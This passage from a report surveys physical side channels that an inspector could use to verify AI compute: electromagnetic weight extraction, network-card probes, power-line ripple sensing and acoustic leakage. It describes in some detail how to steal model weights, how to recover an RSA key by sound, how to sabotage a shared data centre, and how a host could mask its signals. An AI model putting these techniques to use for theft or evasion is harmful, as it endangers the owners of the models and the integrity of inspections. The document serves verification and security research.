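| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 2.9 |

A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The measurements have a correlation of 0.99 with the predictions for a weight of 3 and −0.04 with those for a weight of 5, so the weight is almost certainly 3.

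On a real chip, thousands of other operations mask this effect, so the eavesdropper needs many recordings. With N recordings, the correlations for wrong guesses scatter around zero by about 1/√N. For 100,000 recordings the scatter is about 0.003, so a true correlation of 0.015 would stand out.

The method needs relatively few guesses because it finds one weight at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so 288 such weights take about 74,000 guesses. Guessing them all at once would take up to 256²⁸⁸.

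Horvath and colleagues tested this on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a built-in GPU and an exposed chip. They used infrared photographs to find the GPU's processing blocks and placed a tiny probe over them. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of the two-layer network running on the chip.

The GPU's matrix units normally combine four of these weights in each result. The researchers isolated one weight by setting the inputs for the other three to zero. They also improved the predictions by adding up the expected bit changes for all 16 inputs to which the GPU applies the same weight at once. Earlier work had modelled a single multiplication and needed millions of recordings. The new method needed 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both figures). The researchers identified one weight after about 10,000 recordings when they also combined three moments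 at which the chip used that weight.

An inspector would have little reason to do any of this, and a host would want to keep probes away from exposed chips.

### A language model at one metre

Horvath and colleagues also tried the method from a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 gaming card. Their antenna was 100 cm from the chip, with a pane of glass in between, and they tuned the receiver to the processor's clock at 2,565 MHz. They made 500 recordings for each of 4,000 inputs, or 2 million in total.

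Each result depended on eight weights, and the researchers assumed they already knew seven. The eighth had 5,106 plausible values. They tried to find one weight in each of three parts of the model, and the true value ranked first in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. A random ranking would put the true value in the top twelve only about once in 400 attempts, so the signal does contain information about the weights. However, the ranking identified only one of the three weights outright.

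This is far from copying a large model. If the other seven weights are unknown, the researchers' best method takes up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. For a billion weights, that is roughly 2 × 10²² guesses, each of which must be compared with thousands of recordings. The largest models have hundreds of times as many weights, spread over many chips. The eavesdropper must also hold part of the calculation constant, which is very difficult with a language model because it converts words into fixed lists of numbers. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak at a distance is not yet practical.

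They suggest that a thief could target less than the whole model. Many developers adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, and a thief would need to steal only those weights.

The antenna also picked up a separate burst for each token (a word or part of a word), because a language model writes one token at a time. The bursts grew longer when the GPU processed more requests together. An inspector who saw such a series of bursts could reasonably suspect that a language model was writing text. This usually means inference, although some kinds of training also involve writing text.

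### The network card

Network activity could also help an inspector work out what a machine is doing, since training involves regular exchanges of results between processors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, tested whether a magnetic probe could distinguish kinds of network traffic. They held the probe near a network card (NIC), in this case a small USB adapter, and made one-second recordings at a million readings a second.

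The eight categories were ordinary web use and seven activities typical of hackers, such as flooding a server with requests or scanning it for open ports. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 80.7%, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. Attempts to trick a database with malicious commands were the easiest to recognise, at 91%, and port scans were the hardest, at 69%. The software often confused two ways of searching a website for hidden pages, which produce similar bursts of requests.

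Separating ordinary use from hostile activity was easier. Given one random recording of each, the software would rate the hostile one as more suspicious about 98.5% of the time. On four adapters not used in training, the eight-way score fell to 69.5% on average. A little extra training on each new adapter raised it to 79.4%.

The score stayed near 80% when the signal was 20 dB stronger than the added noise, but fell to 68% at 15 dB and 39% at 10 dB. A probe in a server full of other electronics would therefore have to be very close to the card.

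The signal reflects the timing and volume of traffic, and Wang and colleagues did not recover any message contents. That should make a host more willing to accept a network sensor than one on the processor. But the study included no AI traffic, and its adapters carried at most a few gigabits a second, while cards in AI servers commonly carry hundreds. The study supports the general idea but does not show that an inspector could recognise training this way.

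### Comparing a machine with a trusted recording

Other researchers have used emanations to check that a machine is doing what it should, which is much closer to an inspector's task. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security (LADS) to do this. OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016) gives its budget as $36 million. According to DARPA's *LADS*, the aim was a separate monitor that could use a device's radio emissions, sound, power use or heat to confirm what software the device was running. The programme, now complete, focused on small devices with little computing power to spare for security software.

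The programme's manager pointed out that malicious software cannot tamper with a separate monitor that is not connected to the machine it observes. For the same reason, a host under inspection could not falsify the readings by changing the monitor's software. The host could still change the computation itself or add equipment that produced misleading signals.

Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019), in *IDEA*, built one such monitor with LADS funding. They ran trusted programs on a trusted device, recorded its emissions, and cut the recordings into short overlapping pieces to make a dictionary. The monitor then cut the signal from the device under test into pieces of the same length and looked for the closest match to each. If too much of the signal matched nothing in the dictionary, it raised an alarm. To make a nearby antenna comparable with a more distant one, the researchers rescaled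 every piece:

w = (w₀ − μ) / σ

where w₀ is the original piece, μ its average and σ its standard deviation. This removes differences in strength and keeps the shape.

From up to 3 m away, the monitor detected every attack tested, with less than 1% false alarms. It could detect an insertion of about 200 instructions on one device and 800 on another.

Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2021) reported similar results for a medical syringe pump in *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)*. The attack made the pump move without first checking that the command was genuine. Over 24 hours, their monitor detected all 1,000 attacks and raised 3 false alarms in 1,000 normal runs. In a similar test with a robot arm, it detected more than 98.2% of the attacks. The project also tested its monitoring from as far as 600 feet (180 m),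 using purpose-built antennas.

These devices are far simpler than an AI server. The syringe pump repeats a few distinct activities in a known order, so one out of order is easy to notice. On boards with an operating system, routine background tasks caused many false alarms until the researchers included those tasks in the reference recordings.

The need for a reference recording is the main obstacle to using this approach in an inspection. Khan and colleagues assume that the reference is correct and that nobody can alter it. If a host supplied a reference made while an undeclared program was running, the monitor would classify that program as normal. The inspector would therefore have to watch the recording being made, preferably on a machine chosen at random and with software that both sides had examined.

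The reference must also cover what the machine may legitimately do. A program with 20 successive yes-or-no choices can take about a million paths (2²⁰), too many to record. The researchers aimed to cover the common paths and leave out only rare or brief ones. An AI developer changes its software often, and each significant change could require a new recording. *EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) uses electromagnetic signals for attestation, in which a trusted system checks the code on another device. An inspector would want this kind of check, but this framework is also for small embedded devices.

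### Detecting hidden mining

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects cryptojacking, in which an intruder secretly uses someone else's GPU to mine cryptocurrency. Because it looks only for mining, it does not need a recording of everything else a machine might do. The system consists of a magnetic sensor on the outside of the computer's case and a single-board computer, and costs about $40. Xiao later led the ModelSpy study.

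A GPU works through its mining calculations in large batches, and each batch produces a peak in the current. The frequency of the peaks is therefore

f = H / n

where H is the number of calculations per second and n the number in a batch. A GTX 1080 Ti can hold 22,400 at a time. At 33 million calculations a second, the peaks should come at about 1,473 Hz, and the researchers did find a clear peak near 1.5 kHz. Across 14 GPU models, such predictions were wrong by an average of 4.5%. An inspector could make them from published specifications and a rough idea of the mining program, without a recording from the host.

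MagTracer detected 98.6% of the mining recordings. For every model, it gave a false alarm in at most 0.69% of the recordings of other work, which covered 80 tasks, including AI training. Of those tasks, 36 kept the GPU more than 99% busy, so the system does not only recognise a hard-working GPU.

MagTracer gives a result about once a second, with an average false-alarm rate of 0.31%, so constant monitoring would produce about 270 false alarms a day for each GPU. Requiring several positive results in a row would remove most of them if the errors are independent.

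The researchers also trained the system on one GPU model and tested it on the other 13. It detected 83.3% of the mining on average but only 49% on the RTX 3070, whose background noise was higher. Cao, Xu and colleagues have since applied unsupervised learning, which does not rely on labelled examples, to the same problem in *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*.

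MagTracer worked up to about 24 cm from a metal side panel and 28 cm from a plastic one. Thin metal blocks radio waves well but does little to stop the slowly changing magnetic fields that it measures. In a room with more than 30 servers, the system detected 97.4% of the mining with no false alarms.

Random delays of up to a millisecond did almost nothing to hide the mining. Running two mining programs together lowered detection to 70.6%, and running a demanding graphics program alongside the mining could lower it to below 50%. An intruder who hides mining this way loses income. A host with much more at stake might accept that loss, and could also interfere with the hardware, which a remote intruder cannot do.

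An inspector cannot use the system to determine whether a GPU is training a model, because its software only distinguishes mining from all other work. But it shows that a sensor outside the case can distinguish one kind of work from many others.

### What the host could lose

A host could object that a sensor able to confirm the kind of work may also reveal secret designs, and the evidence for this is strong. MagTracer, which detects mining, and Maia and colleagues, who built a tool for copying neural networks, used the same model of magnetic sensor, at 38,400 and 47,000 readings a second respectively. Apart from the sensor's position, the two systems differed mainly in the software that analysed the readings. A reference recording of the host's normal work creates a similar risk, since it may contain the design the host wants to protect.

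One answer is to limit the sensor's bandwidth. Information theory sets an upper limit on how many bits a signal can carry each second:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth and S/N the signal-to-noise ratio. The table assumes a ratio of 30 dB. It also assumes that the list of layers in a network takes up 4,000 bits, or 40 for each of 100 layers, and that the network has a billion 16-bit weights.

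| Bandwidth | Maximum bits per second | Minimum time to leak the list of layers | Minimum time to leak the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5 kHz (Maia and colleagues' sensor) | 234,000 | 0.02 seconds | 19 hours |
| 3 kHz (enough to detect mining) | 30,000 | 0.1 seconds | 6 days |
| 10 Hz | 100 | 40 seconds | 5 years |

A GPU could approach these speeds only if someone programmed it to transmit secret data through the sensor. Ordinary leakage is far slower. A narrow bandwidth therefore protects the weights very well, but the list of layers is short enough that even a 10 Hz signal could in principle carry it.

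In practice, a 10 Hz filter would also obscure the model's design. Suppose a training step lasts 3 seconds and passes through 100 layers twice, once in each direction. Each pass through a layer takes about 15 milliseconds. A 10 Hz signal gives only one independent reading every 50 milliseconds, so the inspector could see the 3-second rhythm but not the individual layers. A 3 kHz filter would allow about 90 readings in each pass through a layer, which might well reveal the design. The filter should be a physical circuit in front of the recorder, because a software filter would leave the full signal inside the device.

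Even the 3-second rhythm might be sensitive, because together with the number and speed of the processors it gives a rough upper limit on the computation in each step.

A host could also limit what sensors reveal by keeping them away from the chips and allowing them only outside the case or on a cable that feeds many machines. A shared cable would mix the signals from unrelated jobs, but if processors are training in step, the combined signal could still reveal the model's layers.

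The host and the inspector could also restrict the output. MagTracer reports only whether a GPU is mining, and an inspector's device could likewise show only a yes or no and erase the underlying readings. Arms inspectors call such a device an information barrier. The host would have to trust that the device kept no copy of the readings, and the inspector would have to trust that the host had not rigged it.

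MagTracer's resistance to random delays suggests that a host might also be able to add small delays that obscure the boundaries between layers but leave the slower rhythm of the work intact. Researchers could test both this and the 10 Hz filter by running a training detector and Maia and colleagues' software on the same recordings, which none of these studies did.

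## One voltage sensor for a whole group of servers

A facility with thousands of machines would need thousands of the sensors described so far. A cheaper option is to put one voltage sensor on a circuit that many servers share. Each server's power supply leaves a faint ripple on the power line, usually at a slightly different frequency from its neighbours', and the sensor can pick up all the ripples at once.

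### Why power supplies leave a ripple

Mains voltage rises and falls in a smooth wave 50 or 60 times a second. A simple power supply turns this alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC) by charging a capacitor, which draws current only in short bursts near the peak of each wave. These bursts waste cable capacity and disturb other equipment, so regulations require computer power supplies to include power factor correction, a circuit that makes the current follow the voltage's smooth wave. *Data Center Control Against Sub-Synchronous Resonance* (2025) describes such circuits as widespread in modern data centres.

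The circuit contains a coil and an electronic switch. The current through the coil rises while the switch is closed and falls while it is open. By adjusting how long the switch stays in each position, the circuit makes the current follow the wave in tiny zigzags. In servers, the switch typically opens and closes between 40,000 and 150,000 times a second. A filter at the supply's input blocks frequencies above about 150 kHz, but the ripple from the switching is below that and passes onto the power line.

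Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI*, describe the current into a server as

i(t) = a₁ · cos(2πf₀t) + a₂ · cos(2πf₀t) · cos(2πf_p t)

where f₀ is the mains frequency and f_p the switching frequency. The first term delivers the power. The second is the ripple, and a₂ is much smaller than a₁. The mains frequency also appears in the ripple because the zigzags change shape as the current follows the wave. The formula replaces the zigzags with a smooth oscillation, which is reasonable because the switching frequency dominates them.

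By the product rule for cosines, which also gives a modulated carrier its sidebands, the ripple becomes

(a₂/2) · cos(2π(f_p + f₀)t) + (a₂/2) · cos(2π(f_p − f₀)t)

Each supply therefore produces two lines in the spectrum, at its switching frequency plus and minus the mains frequency, and none at the switching frequency. One of the Dell servers in the study switched at 69,648 Hz on 60 Hz mains, so its lines were at 69,588 and 69,708 Hz. The two lines are always 120 Hz apart (100 Hz on 50 Hz mains), which helps software to pair them.

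### Watching the neighbours' power

The voltage drop that makes lights flicker also affects servers that share a circuit. If R is the resistance of the shared wiring, the voltage at the servers is

V = V(source) − R · (i₁ + i₂ + … + i_N)

Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, found that measuring V is a poor way to work out the total current. The voltage from their backup power unit drifted by as much as 5 volts, while the servers changed it by only a few millivolts. But the source contributes almost nothing at the ripple frequencies, so a sensor that filters out all other frequencies picks up mainly the servers' signal.

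Islam and Ren were studying how a customer could sabotage a shared data centre. In many data centres, several companies keep servers on the same electrical supply, and the operator sells more capacity than the supply can deliver because the companies rarely all need their full share at once. A hostile customer who knew when the others were busiest could add load at that moment and cause a power cut. The customer could detect such a peak from the voltage ripple within about a second, whereas fan noise can take a minute to respond.

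The attacker would hide a coin-sized voltage sensor inside the power supply of one of its own servers. For safety, the researchers connected an oscilloscope to the power strip instead. They divided 13 Dell servers among an attacker and three other customers and ran them for 12 hours. The three customers' servers used different power supply models, which switched near 63, 66 and 70 kHz. The strength of the voltage ripple near each frequency tracked that customer's power use, with correlations of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90.

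A high correlation shows when power use rises and falls, but not how many watts are used. One customer's power supplies produced less ripple than the others' at the same load, so an inspector could not compare customers' power use by ripple strength alone.

### Ten servers in five days

Sen Gupta and colleagues used the same effect to estimate how many watts each server used. They connected six Dell and four Lenovo servers to one power strip and measured the voltage at one of its outlets 200,000 times a second. For five days, each server ran a different workload based on records of real demand, such as traffic to Wikipedia. The average error was below about 7% for every server.

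The servers of each make had the same model of power supply, probably from the same production batch. The supplies' coils and capacitors still differed slightly, so each supply had its own switching frequency. The six Dell supplies ranged from 69,548 to 70,113 Hz, and the closest two were 23 Hz apart. The Lenovo supplies ranged more widely, from 65,314 to 67,549 Hz.

The two makes also responded differently to load. In the Lenovo supplies, the ripple grew stronger as the server used more power. In the Dell supplies, its strength stayed the same, but its frequency fell by about 80 Hz between light and heavy load. That is more than the gap between some servers' frequencies, so their lines could cross. The software tracked the lines using each one's usual strength and the assumption that a server's power would not change drastically within a second.

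On some servers, the method was slow to register sudden changes in load. When a Dell server went straight from idle to full load, the estimate took nearly 30 minutes to catch up, while the estimate for a Lenovo server changed at once. An inspector using this method on servers with power supplies like the Dell's would miss the rhythm of training steps that last a few seconds.

The software converts frequency or strength into watts with a straight-line formula for each server:

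power = A · f_p + B (Dell)

power = C · S + D (Lenovo)

where S is the power of the ripple. Data centres usually have a meter for the total power of a group of servers, and the researchers chose A, B, C and D so that the individual estimates added up to its readings. They did not have to switch any server off.

An inspector should be wary of relying on this step. Adding the formulas together merges all the Bs and Ds into one constant, and the inspector cannot tell from the total alone how to divide that constant among the servers. A hidden machine with a steady load and no visible ripple could also go unnoticed as part of the constant. The inspector could measure each server's power separately by watching the host switch each one off once.

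### How long to listen

Suppose two supplies switch at frequencies 40 Hz apart. To separate two steady signals, a recording must last roughly as long as one of them takes to gain a full cycle on the other:

T ≈ 1 / Δf = 1 / 40 = 0.025 seconds

In practice it takes about twice as long, because software usually fades each recording in and out to stop strong lines from spreading over weak ones. The four lines are at −60, −20, +60 and +100 Hz relative to the first supply's switching frequency, so the closest are 40 Hz apart.

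Supplies can be harder to separate when their switching frequencies are farther apart. If the frequencies differ by 120 Hz, the upper line of one supply coincides with the lower line of the other. Two of the Dell supplies differed by 108 Hz, which left only 12 Hz between their nearest lines and raised the minimum recording time to 83 milliseconds.

Longer recordings can separate lines that are closer together, but only while the frequencies stay steady. Islam and Ren found that one supply's frequency mostly stayed within a 100 Hz range over two hours. Sen Gupta and colleagues found that a frequency could shift enough within one second to blur its line, so they divided each second into overlapping quarter-second segments, which can separate lines about 4 Hz apart.

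Seeing rapid changes in load requires shorter recordings. *Data Leakage in Isolated Virtualized Enterprise Computing Systems* (Wolf, Larson and Thornton, 2023) studied a rack of ten servers through a nearby outlet on the same circuit breaker. One server alternated between a second of full load and a second of rest, and the pattern was plainly visible when the researchers analysed the voltage in 20-millisecond pieces. Pieces that short cannot separate frequencies less than about 50 Hz apart, so they would not distinguish the two supplies in the example.

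In this rack, the peak at 30 to 35 kHz became weaker when the server was busy, the opposite of what happened with the Lenovo supplies. An inspector therefore has to learn how each model behaves before interpreting its ripple. Wolf and colleagues describe their conditions as somewhat ideal and have not yet measured how much activity on the other servers would hide the pattern.

Crowding becomes a problem as more supplies share a circuit. If N supplies have their lines scattered at random over a band W hertz wide, the chance that a particular line has no other line within 4 Hz is about

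e^(−16N/W)

because there are 2N lines and each needs a clear space 8 Hz wide. The table compares a band of 7,000 Hz, which covered all ten servers in the five-day test, with one of 700 Hz, which is about the range of the six Dell servers' lines.

| Supplies on the circuit | Clear lines, mixed models (7,000 Hz) | Clear lines, one model (700 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 80% |
| 50 | 89% | 32% |
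| 200 | 63% | 1% |

Sen Gupta and colleagues estimate that a sensor might have to cover up to 200 servers of 250 watts each, though they tested only ten. They expect variety among the supplies to limit the overlap. But an AI hall is more likely to contain thousands of supplies of the same model, which makes the last column more relevant. They also suggest inferring an overlapped server's power from another server that runs the same application. This assumes that the overlapped server is doing the same work as similar machines, which an inspector may need to check.

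On the other hand, AI servers use so much power that fewer fit on a circuit. A 50-kilowatt circuit can feed 200 ordinary servers but only about five AI servers with eight GPUs each. If each AI server has six power supplies, there are 30 on the circuit. By the same formula, about half of their lines would be clear even if all the supplies were the same model, and about three-quarters of the supplies would have at least one clear line.

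### A count to set against the inventory

An inspector could use the sensor to count the active supplies on a circuit and estimate the load on each, then compare both with the host's declared inventory. If the host declares five servers with six supplies each, the inspector should find at most 30 pairs of lines. Finding 36 would suggest an undeclared server. A count below 30 would be less informative, because some lines may overlap and some supplies may be switched off.

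The loads would help an inspector test the host's claims about how servers are used. A server that the host describes as idle, for example, should not draw full power. Supplies whose loads rise and fall together may belong to machines that share a job, which could help the inspector estimate the size of a training run. But power draw does not show what a machine is computing, or whether it is computing at all, because a heating element connected to an ordinary computer power supply would look like a busy server.

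Sen Gupta and colleagues also propose using their sensor to independently check conventional power meters, which may be faulty or have been tampered with. An inspector could likewise use it to check the host's own power records.

The researchers estimate that a purpose-built sensor would cost about $20, although they used laboratory instruments in their tests. With one sensor for every 50 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt facility would need 2,000 sensors, costing about $40,000. Installing them and protecting them from tampering would probably cost far more.

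### Where the signal stops

A sensor receives ripple only from its own part of the electrical network. Transformers block most of the ripple, so an inspector cannot monitor a whole building from its grid connection. Large data centres also distribute power over three sets of wires, called phases, whose voltages peak at different times. When Sen Gupta and colleagues connected servers to two phases, each sensor picked up only the servers on its own phase.

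Some servers connect between two phases instead of between one phase and the neutral wire, and their ripple reaches all three. For phases a, b and c, Islam and Ren give the ripple voltage between a and b as

V_ab = −R · (2I_ab − I_bc − I_ca)

with matching equations for the other two pairs. They propose solving the three equations to find the currents I_ab, I_bc and I_ca. However, the three voltages always add up to zero, so the third equation contains no new information, and two equations cannot determine three unknown currents. An inspector who can separate the supplies by frequency avoids this problem. A supply connected between a and b produces a line twice as strong in V_ab as in either of the other voltages, which also shows where it is connected. Islam and Ren tested the three-phase case only by simulation, using recordings from their 13 servers.

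A host who wanted to hide a machine could put a filter between it and the shared wiring. Islam and Ren expect ordinary filters to weaken the ripple without removing it completely, but the heavy power-line filters of a shielded room could make it undetectable. An isolating transformer, which Sen Gupta and colleagues used to keep outside noise away from a server they were testing, might also keep the server's ripple from reaching an inspector's sensor. A host could also add noise between 40 and 100 kHz to mask the ripple from every power supply on the circuit. An inspector would notice the noise but still be unable to count the machines. The inspector would therefore need to trace the wiring and look for such equipment as well as read the sensor.

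The power supplies in AI servers may be harder to read than those in the experiments, which were rated at no more than 750 watts. Supplies of about a kilowatt or more may use two correction circuits that switch at slightly different moments. According to Islam and Ren, this makes the peaks lower and wider. The ripple would still grow with the load, but the peaks of neighbouring supplies would overlap more.

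In some AI racks, servers share power supplies instead of each having their own. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks have up to eight power shelves, which convert AC to 54-volt DC for the whole rack. If one of the rack's 18 servers goes idle, the load on the shelves falls by about 6% at most, which is less than the largest average error in the five-day test. A sensor could show how busy the rack is, but would probably miss the change in one server.

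### The move to direct current

Power factor correction is needed only where AC is converted to DC. If a data centre converts the power centrally and distributes DC to its racks, the servers no longer need correction circuits, and the ripple from those circuits disappears from the servers' wiring. Islam and Ren mentioned this in 2018 as a possible defence, but did not expect the industry to replace so much equipment soon.

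AI has since given the industry a reason to do so. A rack that uses hundreds of kilowatts needs very thick cables at low voltage. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the cables can be thinner. NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft have been developing a common design for 800-volt DC. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* sets out three stages, each moving the conversion farther from the processors.

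| Stage | Planned date | Where AC becomes DC | Smallest unit a sensor on the AC side could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rack | Third quarter of 2026 | Beside the computing racks | One or a few racks |
| Power centre | Third quarter of 2027 | Once for a row or group of rows | A row or group of rows |
| Power block | 2029 for the most advanced version | Centrally for the hall | A block of up to 4.8 megawatts |

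Most AI halls have not reached the first stage. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* described most existing AI facilities as designed around AC. The power rack is meant to fit into these buildings without changes to their electrical systems. TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects the rack to be optional for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation and more widely used in the next one, Rubin Ultra.

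The research firm SemiAnalysis has forecast that large-scale use of 800-volt DC throughout a facility could slip from 2027 to beyond 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*). The firm also expects Kyber, the NVIDIA rack designed for this voltage, to be delayed until 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). NVIDIA denies that Kyber is late (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*).

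Some data centres reportedly run on 800-volt DC already. In November 2026, the Chinese company Envision announced that an 800-volt DC system was running at its AI data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and called it the first commercial installation of its kind (Tom's Hardware, *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system*). But NAND Research lists a 40-megawatt Foxconn data centre in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, as already operating on 800-volt DC. An inspector can therefore no longer assume that every AI hall has AC at the rack.

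During the transition from AC to DC power, a sensor might work best on the least important machines. StorageReview expects storage, network switches and cooling equipment to stay on AC while the GPU racks change to DC. An inspector could still count the storage servers individually, but would see the GPUs only as a combined load on the power racks.

Measuring the DC wiring might recover some of the lost detail. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a converter in the Kyber rack that reduces 800 volts to 12 volts beside the GPU. This converter also works by switching, so it may leave a ripple. DC has no mains wave to split the ripple into two spectral lines, so each converter would produce a single line at its switching frequency. Sen Gupta and colleagues consider their own method unsuitable for DC, and neither they nor Islam and Ren tried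 measuring the DC wiring.

The new designs also include capacitors and batteries to protect the grid from sudden changes in GPU load. NVIDIA cites joint research with Microsoft and OpenAI on the large oscillations that synchronised training can cause. Equipment that smooths these oscillations would also weaken the training rhythm an inspector hopes to find, so the sensor would need to be between this equipment and the GPUs.

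## Sound from processors, fans and cooling plant

Switching to direct current would remove much of the ripple from the servers' wiring, but the machines would still make sound. Electronic parts whine as their load changes, server fans speed up to carry away heat, and the cooling plant outside works harder when the servers are busy. The whine can change within milliseconds of a change in the computation, but a microphone has to be within a few metres to record it. Sensors can detect cooling plant from much farther away, but its sound indicates little more than how much heat the building is giving off.

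### A secret key in the whine of a laptop

In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2013), Genkin, Shamir and Tromer recovered a secret 4,096-bit key for RSA, a widely used cipher, from the sound of a laptop. The attack took about an hour against a Lenovo ThinkPad T61 in an ordinary office.

The sound came from the circuit that regulates the processor's voltage. It continued when the researchers disabled the fan, disk and loudspeakers. A sheet of cork in front of the microphone almost completely muffled it, which ruled out radio interference. On an old desktop motherboard, they chilled the regulator's capacitors one at a time with freezing spray. Only one changed the sound dramatically, and it had a bulging vent, a sign of wear. Older machines generally leaked more useful sound, so new servers may be harder to hear. *SoK* (2023), a survey of acoustic side channels,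 notes that the effect extends to any digital circuit whose current varies with its workload.

A microphone cannot follow a processor's individual operations, but work that repeats for long enough produces a recognisable sound. Ordinary microphones reach about 20 kHz, and a 2 GHz processor completes 100,000 clock cycles during one cycle of a 20 kHz tone. If a processor performs two billion additions a second, a loop of 50,000 additions repeats 40,000 times a second and a loop of 20,000 repeats 100,000 times a second. The loops could therefore produce tones at 40 and 100 kHz, which an ultrasonic microphone can pick up. Genkin and colleagues easily told loops of different lengths apart on an old Compaq laptop, and they could distinguish an idle processor from a busy one on almost all the machines they tested.

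An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q. Their product n is public, so anyone who discovers q can divide n by it to find p. GnuPG, the encryption program in the experiment, decrypts a message by doing a long calculation with p and then another with q. The researchers could hear the change between the two calculations and tell which of several keys the laptop was using. They could hear the bits of the key only when they chose the messages themselves.

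They worked out q one bit at a time, starting from the highest. For each unknown bit, they made a number g from the bits they already knew, followed by a 0 and then all 1s. g is smaller than q if the unknown bit is 1, and at least as large as q if it is 0.

Suppose q is 53, or 110101 in binary. The highest bit is always 1, so the first test number is 101111, or 47. This is smaller than 53, so the second bit is 1. The next test number is 110111, or 55, which is larger than 53, so the third bit is 0.

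The laptop's sound reveals which number is larger. GnuPG replaces the number it receives with the remainder after division by q. A g smaller than q stays unchanged, with its long row of 1s, while a larger one becomes a random-looking number. (GnuPG skipped this division for numbers of similar length to q, so the researchers sent g + n, which leaves the same remainder.) The program then multiplies by this remainder 2,048 times. The row of 1s produces many zeros inside the multiplication routine, which skips some of its work when a value is zero. Because the multiplication is repeated so often, the effect of one secret bit lasts for hundreds of milliseconds. In one example from Genkin and colleagues, the strongest tone was at 35.2 kHz for a 0 and 38.1 kHz for a 1.

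An attacker who has the top 1,024 bits of q can compute the rest with a known mathematical method, so the hour of listening works out to about 3.5 seconds for each bit needed. The researchers could deliver their messages by e-mail because a popular add-on for the Thunderbird mail program decrypted incoming mail automatically.

The range depended on the frequency of the leaked sound, since the most sensitive microphones cover only lower frequencies. The researchers recovered keys from some laptops that leaked between 15 and 22 kHz, at about 1 m with a sensitive microphone and at 4 m when they placed it in a $40 plastic dish. With a mobile phone, they recovered keys from certain laptops at 30 cm.

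GnuPG's developers released versions that resisted the attack when the paper appeared. An inspector doesn't need the host's keys, but could also use a chosen input. If the host agreed to run a test program that switched between heavy and light work at a rate the inspector picked on the spot, a matching tone would confirm that a particular machine was running it. Without choosing the input, an inspector can expect to learn only coarse facts, such as whether the processor is busy.

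Even this might not work in a server hall. Genkin and colleagues tested laptops and a few desktops. They describe hiding a microphone inside a server to attack its neighbours, but only as a hypothetical case. They also note that most computer fan noise is below 10 kHz and can be filtered out. However, server halls have far more fans, and these spin faster than laptop fans.

### Fan arithmetic

Each time a fan blade passes a fixed point, it produces a small pulse of pressure. A fan with b blades that turns r times a minute therefore has a tone at

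f = b × r / 60

The loudness also depends on speed. Air flowing through a server at Q cubic metres a second carries away heat at a rate of

P = ρ · c · Q · ΔT

where ρ is the density of air, c its heat capacity and ΔT the rise in its temperature. If the temperature rise stays the same, a server that uses twice as much power needs twice as much air, and its fans have to turn about twice as fast. Islam, Yang and colleagues, in *Why Some Like It Loud* (2018), cite an empirical rule that the energy of the noise grows with the fifth power of the airflow. Doubling the speed multiplies it by 2⁵, or 32, which is 15 dB.

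| Speed of a seven-blade fan | Tone | Noise compared with 6,000 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 rpm | 350 Hz | −15 dB |
| 6,000 rpm | 700 Hz | 0 dB |
| 9,000 rpm | 1,050 Hz | +9 dB |
| 12,000 rpm | 1,400 Hz | +15 dB |

Real servers roughly follow this rule. Islam and colleagues ran four Dell servers at different loads in a quiet laboratory and found that the noise energy grew with the wattage raised to the power of 6.8, so a 10% rise in wattage would add nearly 3 dB. The noise had no single clear tone because each server had seven fans and controlled their speeds separately.

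### Listening to the neighbours

Islam and colleagues studied the same sabotage of shared data centres as in the voltage-sensor experiment, but this time the attacker used four microphones.

The researchers' university data centre was much noisier than the laboratory. With a microphone in front of a rack of 20 servers, they recorded almost the same noise energy whether the rack was using 2.8 or 4 kilowatts, because the air conditioner drowned out the servers. Its large blowers turn slowly and produce mostly low frequencies. When the researchers filtered out everything below 200 Hz, the noise energy at the higher load was about 1.7 times that at the lower one. By the laboratory formula, the ratio should have been 11, so much of the remaining sound must have come from outside the rack.

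A nearby rack can also drown out others. If sound energy falls with the square of the distance, a busy rack 1 m from the microphone contributes more than twice as much as two equally busy racks at 2 and 3 m combined (1 compared with 0.25 + 0.11). A loud recording may therefore mean only that the nearest rack is busy.

The researchers used the differences between the microphones to separate the sources. The sounds of separate fans are unrelated, so their energies simply add up. For microphone m,

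y_m = a_m1 · x₁ + a_m2 · x₂ + … + e_m

where x₁ and x₂ are the noise energies of the sources, the a values show how much of each reaches the microphone, and e_m is everything else. The attacker knows only the y values. A technique called non-negative matrix factorisation looks for a few patterns over time that reproduce all the recordings when added together in different proportions. It allows no negative values, since a source cannot emit less than no sound.

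The solution is not unique, so the software may combine several racks into one source or split one server between two. It also loses the absolute scale, so it can show that a group of servers is louder than usual but not how many watts they are using.

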